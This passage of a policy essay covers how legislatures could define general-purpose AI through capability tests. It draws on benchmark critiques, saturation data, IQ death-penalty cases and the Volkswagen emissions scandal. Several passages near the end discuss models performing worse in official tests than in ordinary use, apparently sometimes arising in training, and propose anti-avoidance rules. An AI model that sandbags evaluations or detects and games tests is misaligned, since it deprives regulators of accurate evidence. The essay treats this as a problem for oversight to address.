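- 32.4 percent compared the results with a human baseline
- 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Even a familiar exam can be a poor measure of ability because of the questions it uses. The American mathematics competition AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. About a fifth of the benchmarks also require a special output format, and a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong may lose the point. If a law attached duties to high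 scores, that model could avoid those duties despite having the ability.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review covers academic papers, not companies' internal tests. A paper that presents no evidence of construct validity may still contain a good benchmark, although a regulator would have no easy way to tell.

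For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, which they found by starting with well-cited criticisms of benchmarks and following references and later citations. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write that their views are not the Commission's official position. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation of data, misaligned incentives, weak construct validity and risks that nobody has thought to test for. They also criticise testing models only once and on text alone, even though people use many models with images, with other software and over long conversations.

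Eriksson and colleagues collected only critical work, so their review shows what can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often. Bean and colleagues report how often some of these problems occur, and their figures suggest that weak justification is common even at the field's leading conferences. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need the same scrutiny as the models they test. That includes any benchmarks the Commission uses to place a model in the AI Act's upper tier.

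### General ability and specific danger

A legislature could try to avoid the gaps in specific tests by measuring general ability and treating the most capable models as the most dangerous, roughly as the EU's upper tier does.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, Vanschoren (2025) argues that this is not enough. He points out that a model below the frontier in general ability might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. A test of general reasoning might also fail to show that a model can work out how to make a dangerous biological agent.

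The best reply is that the abilities are related, but even a strong correlation leaves many exceptions. Vanschoren says that high-impact capabilities correlate strongly with the potential for harmful behaviour, and factor analyses have found that models good at one test tend to be good at others. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that a dangerous skill correlates with general ability at 0.73, the average correlation between the tests in Ilić and Gignac's study. A law that covered the top tenth of models for general ability would then miss about half of the top tenth for the dangerous skill. A law that covered the top 30 percent would still miss about 15 percent of that group.

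The 0.73 correlation comes from ordinary tests, and the correlation for a dangerous skill may well be lower. Developers can train a specialised model on data about viruses, or remove such data from a general one, and either choice would weaken the link between general ability and the dangerous skill. General ability is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, as long as the threshold is low.

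Vanschoren proposes classifying models by both their general capability and their harmful tendencies. To limit the cost, he would test in two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes fairly cheap tests of general ability, together with efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. Models above a minimum level of ability, and those for use in high-risk fields such as medicine, go on to detailed tests for specific dangers, including CBRN and cyber offence.

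This saves money but partly recreates the problem he describes. A model with modest general ability and unusual skill in cyberattacks would normally leave the process after the first tier, because that tier has no cyber test. The exception for models designed for sensitive fields would cover it only if the regulator knew about that skill. Adding a short test for each of the four risks to the first tier would solve much of this problem, at some extra cost.

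Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature but says tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He also calls for experts to design the tests for their own fields, such as biologists for biological risks.

Many safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it could carry them out. A model that refuses may still be able to help if someone rewords the request or trains the model not to refuse. Prandi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks. If so, a law that exempted models with good safety scores might exempt some of the most capable ones.

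Emmerson and colleagues let users of their online dashboard decide how much weight to give to ability. They combine a model's safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*, both from 0 to 100:

combined score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if the weight *w* is 0, which counts only its behaviour, and 40 if *w* is 1, which counts only its lack of ability. A legislature also has to choose how much a capable model's good behaviour should count in its favour, because no measurement can settle that.

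### How long a pass mark lasts

A pass mark that distinguishes the best models from the rest may stop doing so within months. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of visual puzzles, rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of advanced mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026.

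If the odds of a correct answer grew at a steady rate between those dates, the leading score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 50 percent after about eight months and took five months to climb from 25 to 75 percent. For FrontierMath, the same calculation gives about six months to pass 50 percent and just under five months for the climb. A statute that set its pass mark at 50 percent in the summer of 2025 would have covered no model at first, but the leading models would have passed that mark by early 2026, sooner than many legislatures could amend it.

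The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. The first used the original 50 problems in Tier 4, but in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a corrected set of 43. The update addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. If every error had caused the benchmark to reject a right answer, a model that solved every problem in the original collection would have scored only 58 percent, and a law with a pass mark of 60 percent would have exempted it. The actual effect on scores was probably smaller, since some errors may not have changed the expected answer.

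Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this kind of ageing in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score yet achieved, that it can no longer reliably distinguish them. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the error expected in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ expected error)²)

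An index near 1 means that the gap could easily be noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (0.7 or more). The proportion was 43 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the expected error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90 percent on that test and the fifth scores 86, the index is 0.79, which they class as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions, the expected error shrinks and the index falls to almost zero. When they recalculated the index using the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same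 category, although their ranking hardly changed.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study is weak evidence on whether secrecy helps. They named ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 later rose to 92.5 percent, which shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date.

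Vanschoren suggests that the authorities review capability and safety benchmarks every six months, which roughly matches the pace of the two examples. ADeLe's demand scales are another partial remedy, because evaluators can add harder questions without changing what the lower levels mean.

Saturation is a serious problem for a law that compares models with one another, as the EU's upper tier does, but less of a problem for a law about a fixed danger. If a valid test shows that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the danger remains even when every new model passes the test.

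## Writing a capability test into a statute

Legislators who want to use a capability test despite these weaknesses can learn from two older areas of law that rely on tests. American courts use IQ scores to help decide which prisoners a state may execute, and governments use emissions tests to decide which cars a company may sell.

### A cut-off of 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with an intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Constitution forbids. The Court left the states to determine who qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). Doctors look for intellectual functioning well below average and difficulty with the skills of everyday life, both appearing before adulthood. Several states tied the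 first criterion to an IQ score of 70 or below, which is at least two standard deviations below the average of 100.

Florida did not let prisoners who scored above 70 on an IQ test present any other evidence of intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71, although his teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held the rule unconstitutional by five votes to four. Florida treated the score as final, while experts would also consider other evidence. The state also ignored the test's standard error of measurement, which describes how much a person's score would typically vary over repeated tests. A score of 71 means, with 95 percent confidence, that the person's true score is between 66 and 76.

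The Court required states to hear other evidence when the margin of error around a score reaches 70, but it did not reject 70 as a cut-off. Hall did not challenge the states that set their cut-off at 75 or higher. A legislature can therefore allow for measurement error either by moving the cut-off or by keeping it and examining more evidence about anyone close to it.

The wording of Florida's statute allowed for a margin of error, and a 2001 legislative staff analysis noted that the IQ cutoff could extend up to 75, but the state's highest court read it as a fixed 70. Arizona's statute requires courts to take the margin of error into account. A law on AI should do the same, because a court might otherwise treat the pass mark as exact.

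In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), Bobby James Moore had a test score of 74, with a margin of error that gave a range of 69 to 79. A Texas court disregarded the lower part of the range, partly because Moore had seemed depressed when he took the test and might have done better otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because a further source of uncertainty cannot make a test more precise. An AI developer might similarly claim that its model's score was too high because some questions had leaked. That would be a good reason to repeat the test with new questions, but not to ignore the upper half of the range.

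### Five scores and no agreed formula

Many prisoners have taken several IQ tests, and neither decision explained how to combine the results. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, who was on death row in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal trial court called it a close case, considered evidence about his everyday abilities, and found him intellectually disabled.

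On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without answering the question. The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained* gives the vote as 5–4. The dismissal effectively spares Smith from execution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life* (2026).

Smith's five scores give different results under different rules. The calculations below assume that each test has a standard error of 2.5 points and that the errors are independent.

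| Rule | Result | 95 percent range | Does the range reach 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 | 73.1 to 82.9 | No |
| Mean | 74.6 | 72.4 to 76.8 | No |
| Median | 74 | 71.4 to 76.6 | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.85 | 72.9 | 70.6 to 75.3 | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.80 | 72.3 | 69.9 to 74.7 | Yes |
| Lowest score | 72 | 67.1 to 76.9 | Yes |

A composite score treats the five tests as one long test and places the total on the IQ scale. Smith's scores fall short of 100 by 127 points in total, so if any two tests correlate at *r*:

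composite = 100 − 127 ÷ √(5 + 20*r*)

If the tests correlated perfectly, the composite would equal the mean, 74.6. In practice it is lower, because scoring about 75 on five tests is rarer than scoring 75 on one. The two correlations in the table are invented but plausible, and the choice between them determines whether the range reaches 70.

The justices disagreed about whether courts need a formula. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have let them use a composite, a median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He objected strongly to relying on the lower end of the lowest score's range. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that none of the experts in the case had used a formula to combine the scores, and that no state legislature appeared to require one.

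They also disagreed about which scores to trust. Alito cited research suggesting that anxiety, illness or lack of effort can lower a score while little can raise it, so higher scores are more reliable. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that, because of regression to the mean, a person whose scores are all far below average probably has a true score even further below. Regression to the mean usually moves the best estimate for a single extreme score closer to the average, but a composite of several low scores does come out below their mean.

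A regulator with several test results for one AI model would face the same problem. Leaked answers can raise a model's score and a poor test harness can lower it, so there is no general reason to prefer the highest or the lowest result. The statute should fix the method of combining results before anyone knows them.

### Where models differ from defendants

The death-penalty cases are a good guide to what a test score can prove. In *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a flawed test can repeatedly produce similar scores, so a consistent result is not conclusive. Consistent scores on a benchmark with broken questions are inconclusive for the same reason.

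They are a poorer guide to who should get the benefit of the doubt, because the Court was protecting people from wrongful execution. If a law covers a company by mistake, the company faces extra costs, but a mistaken exemption may put the public at risk. A legislature can therefore reasonably decide doubtful cases against the developer, at least if the duties are light.

The evidence also differs. IQ tests have well-studied standard errors, and courts can consult medical diagnostic manuals, but AI evaluators have no comparable manual. A new model also has no school records or relatives to describe its everyday abilities, although its developer may have records of internal use.

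An evaluator can give a model the same test a thousand times without the model learning from it, provided that the evaluator clears the model's memory between runs. This makes it easy to reduce the effect of random variation between runs. Repeating the test does not correct for an unlucky choice of questions, which requires new questions.

### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring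 emissions on the road with portable equipment.

The United States and the EU had both banned such "defeat devices" years earlier. The EU's 2007 regulation covers, roughly, any part of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving. The bans gave regulators a legal basis for acting against Volkswagen, but tests outside the laboratory were needed to expose the cheating.

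Europe therefore added tests on public roads, which have applied to new types of car since September 2017. The legal limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. At first the road test allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. From 2020 it allowed new types 1.5 times as much, or 120 milligrams. The extra 40 milligrams covered the uncertainty of portable equipment, which gave manufacturers the benefit of any measurement error.

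A company that offers its AI model online could do much the same by recognising a regulator's account and sending its requests to a weaker model. The regulator could respond by buying access anonymously, as an ordinary customer, and comparing the results.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Instruments can measure a car's nitrogen oxide emissions both in a laboratory and on a motorway, but no instrument measures an AI model's generality during ordinary use. Observing that use could also mean reading customers' private conversations. Investigators can find a defeat device by examining a car's software, but a model's tendency to do worse in tests may be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. That tendency could also arise in training without the developer intending it.

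### Who sets the number

A pass mark in the statute has the authority of an elected legislature, and companies cannot lobby a regulator to change it quietly. It also gives fair notice, which matters most if a violation can lead to prison. But the legislature may amend it too slowly to keep up with benchmark scores.

A regulator can act faster than a legislature and has more technical staff, but the legislature may give it too little guidance. After *Atkins* left the definition of intellectual disability to the states, the Supreme Court had to intervene repeatedly over how they applied it. As a reasonable compromise, the statute could define the capacity, the comparison group and the treatment of measurement error, and the regulator could set the threshold within those limits. Burden and colleagues suggest publishing the reasons for a threshold along with the threshold.

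The legislature also has to decide whether to apply a compute threshold or a capability test first. In the EU's upper tier, high compute creates a presumption that the law covers a model, and test results can rebut it. Under this approach, developers know early whether their model is presumed to be covered, and most models never need a full test. But regulators may never notice a small model with unusual abilities.

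The reverse arrangement starts with a test score and lets the developer cite low compute as evidence against it. This would catch more small models, including those trained on a larger model's outputs, but every developer would have to take the test. Low compute is also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability it has just shown. At most, it is a reason to suspect that the answers leaked and to order a second test. A better arrangement would use compute to decide which models take a full test automatically, give the rest a cheap screening test, and classify models by their results on the full test.

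### One clause with numbers

Suppose a statute covers every model with a mean score of at least 4.0 on the four-domain test proposed for the EU definition. GPT-4o scored 3.90. Burden and colleagues report no standard error for this figure, so assume that it is 0.1. The 95 percent range is then:

3.90 ± 1.96 × 0.1 = about 3.70 to 4.10

The range includes 4.0, so the score does not settle the case, and the clause has to specify whom the uncertainty counts against. The table shows how much this choice matters for GPT-4o and for two hypothetical models with true scores of 4.1 and 3.9.

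| Treatment of doubt | Lowest score covered | GPT-4o | Chance of wrongly exempting a true 4.1 | Chance of wrongly covering a true 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the error | 4.00 | Exempt | 16% | 16% |
| Developer bears the doubt | 3.80 | Covered | Under 1% | 83% |
| Regulator bears the doubt | 4.20 | Exempt | 83% | Under 1% |

If the developer bears the doubt, the law covers a model unless the whole error range of its score is below 4.0. That rule would cover five of the 15 models in the original trial. If the regulator bears the doubt, the law covers a model only if the whole range is above 4.0, and it would cover three. A law that ignored the error would cover four. The results would be the same if the law covered every model whose true score was more likely than not to be at least 4.0.

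More testing can reduce the doubt. If GPT-4o took four equally long tests with different questions and again averaged 3.90, the standard error would halve to 0.05 and the range would run from 3.80 to just under 4.00. Two or three tests would not be enough. The clause could read:

> This Act applies to a model with a mean score of at least 4.0 on the prescribed test. If the 95 percent range of the score includes 4.0, the regulator shall give the model three further tests with new questions and use the mean of all four results. If the range still includes 4.0, this Act applies unless the developer shows by other evidence that the model cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks.

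GPT-4o would be exempt if its average stayed at 3.90. If it rose to 3.95, the range would be 3.85 to 4.05, and the developer would have to produce other evidence. The idea in the clause's last sentence that a borderline score should open an inquiry comes from *Hall*, but the clause puts the burden on the developer. A law with criminal penalties should put it on the prosecution.

The words "all four results" also matter, because if a developer could choose its lowest result, a model with a true score of 4.1 would have about a 50 percent chance of falling outside the definition, instead of 16 percent.

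### A mean, a minimum or a count

The rule for combining abilities also affects how often chance decides the outcome. Suppose that each of the four domain scores has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, which gives the mean a standard error of 0.1. A model with the same true score in every domain would have these chances of coming under the law:

| Rule | True score 4.1 | True score 3.9 |
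|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 4.0 | 84% | 16% |
| At least 4.0 in three of the four domains | 64% | 9% |
| At least 4.0 in all four domains | 23% | 1% |

Requiring a minimum in every ability would wrongly exempt more than three quarters of such models at 4.1, because one unlucky result is enough to exempt a model. With ten abilities instead of four, the requirement would exempt almost all of them.

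The mean is therefore the best choice if accuracy near the threshold matters most, although it can hide a missing ability. Requiring a minimum in every ability makes sense if the law's purpose depends on all of them, for example because a model that can't plan could not cause the harm in question. The statute should then allow a margin of error for each ability. Counting passes tolerates one real weakness or one unlucky result, which fits a definition of "a wide range" fairly well, but a developer can exploit this by weakening two abilities and leaving the others untouched.

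### The conditions of the test

A statute or regulation also has to specify the harness, the setup used to run the models during the test. Burden and colleagues recommend testing every model without human help and with the same prompt format, settings and tools, all specified in advance. They would also reword some questions to check that small changes in wording do not affect the result.

Testing every model in the same fixed harness is fairer to companies and lets others repeat the test, but the developer's own software is closer to what customers use. If a law is meant to address what people can do with a model, it could require a test with each and use the higher score. The list of permitted tools should depend on the ability being tested.

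Burden and colleagues also want the test data and software to be public, but suggest restricting access to test sets so that developers cannot deliberately make their models underperform. A regulator cannot do both with the same questions at once, but it could publish the software, keep the current questions secret, and release each set after retiring it.

### Who tests and who pays

Developers can test their own models most cheaply because they already have the computers and staff, but they also have the most to gain from a convenient result. A regulator has no such interest but may struggle to hire people who can get the best out of an unfamiliar model. Independent laboratories are a compromise, provided the developer does not choose the laboratory. European carmakers used to choose and pay the firms that tested their cars. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU gave the Commission power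 to check cars itself and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

Smith's case shows that two testers can disagree even when their scores are similar. Alabama's expert measured his IQ at 74 and the defence's expert at 78. Each testified for the side that had hired him, although the defence's expert had obtained the higher score. A statute can reduce such disputes by having the regulator appoint one tester and letting the developer challenge the method and data.

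The developer should normally pay for the capability test, because it profits from the model. A flat fee would burden small companies and universities, so the fee could rise with revenue, and public money could pay for the initial screening. If the regulator collects the fee and pays the testing laboratory, the laboratory has less reason to please the developer.

### Avoidance and revision

A rule against avoidance could, like the ban on defeat devices, forbid developers from designing, training or configuring a model to perform worse in an official test than in ordinary use. This would cover hidden switches and weaker models supplied to regulators. It would not cover ordinary safety training, which makes a model refuse dangerous requests from everyone, so the statute should separately require developers to give testers a version without those refusals.

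Exceptions in the statute need careful drafting. The EU's ban on defeat devices has an exception for protecting the engine, and some carmakers relied on it to justify weaker emission controls in cold weather. The Court of Justice interpreted the exception narrowly in 2020 and 2022. An AI law with a broad exception for "safety" would invite similar arguments.

The harder case is a model that underperforms without the developer's knowledge. The regulator should be able to disregard the score whether or not the developer knew, but should fine the developer only if it knew of the problem or failed to look for it. The law also needs a rule on separate models that customers always use together.

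A legal test of ability can become outdated if it is not revised, as happened in Texas. The state's highest criminal court assessed whether Moore was intellectually disabled using a 1992 medical manual and seven factors of its own, including whether a person could lie effectively. In *Moore*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that states need not follow everything in the latest medical guide but may not disregard current medical standards.

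A statute that names one version of a benchmark will go out of date in the same way. One that refers to "the current version" stays up to date but lets the benchmark's publisher change the scope of the law. The regulator could avoid both problems by reviewing the questions every six months, as Vanschoren suggests, and formally adopting each new version. It should change the pass mark less often and only after consultation.

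A revision can also affect models already on the market. Europe's road tests applied to new types of car in 2017 and to all new cars from 2019, but not to cars that people already owned. A developer can retest and update an online model at any time, so a transition period of a few months would be enough. The developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, which is a good reason to apply new duties only to later releases of downloadable models.

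### Regulating something other than general ability

A legislature could avoid most of these choices by regulating specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, instead of defining general-purpose AI. Legislators would not have to decide how many abilities make a model general, and the law could cover a narrow model that is good at only one dangerous thing. But it would miss dangers that nobody has listed. It would still need a pass mark, a harness and a rule about measurement error, and tests for some dangers are immature. It also would not suit duties unrelated to danger, such as informing the businesses that build on a model.

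A law could instead regulate developers by their size or spending, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For instance, if a law covered every company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, accountants could decide whether it applied. A company could not escape the law by removing an ability from a model, training just below a compute threshold or dividing a model in two. The law could also cover the company's security and its use of unreleased models, which a test of a finished product would miss.

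This approach is weak because spending is also a proxy. A company that spent $50 million training a small model on the outputs of a larger one would be exempt, however capable the small model was. A large company might be covered even if all its models were harmless. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count a corporate group as one developer.

The third alternative is to regulate uses, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. The EU AI Act already does this for high-risk systems. A regulator can then test a hiring tool on job applications without asking whether the model behind it is general, and specialists in each field can set the standard. But criminals do not register their uses, and a model can cause harm before it has any declared use, for example if someone steals it. A hospital that uses a faulty model may also be unable to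 correct it, because only the developer can retrain it.

Burden and colleagues mention a case in which how a model is used could reasonably matter more than what it can do. A developer might use cryptographic checks to ensure that a general model runs only inside one device, such as a particular robot. A capability test would class the model as general-purpose, although customers could use it in only one product.

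A statute can combine these approaches. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A legislature could similarly use company size to decide who must submit models for testing and dangerous-capability tests to decide which models need strict safeguards, and it could regulate everyday products by how they are used. It would then need a general-ability score only for duties that depend on breadth of ability, where misclassifying a model near the pass mark does less damage.
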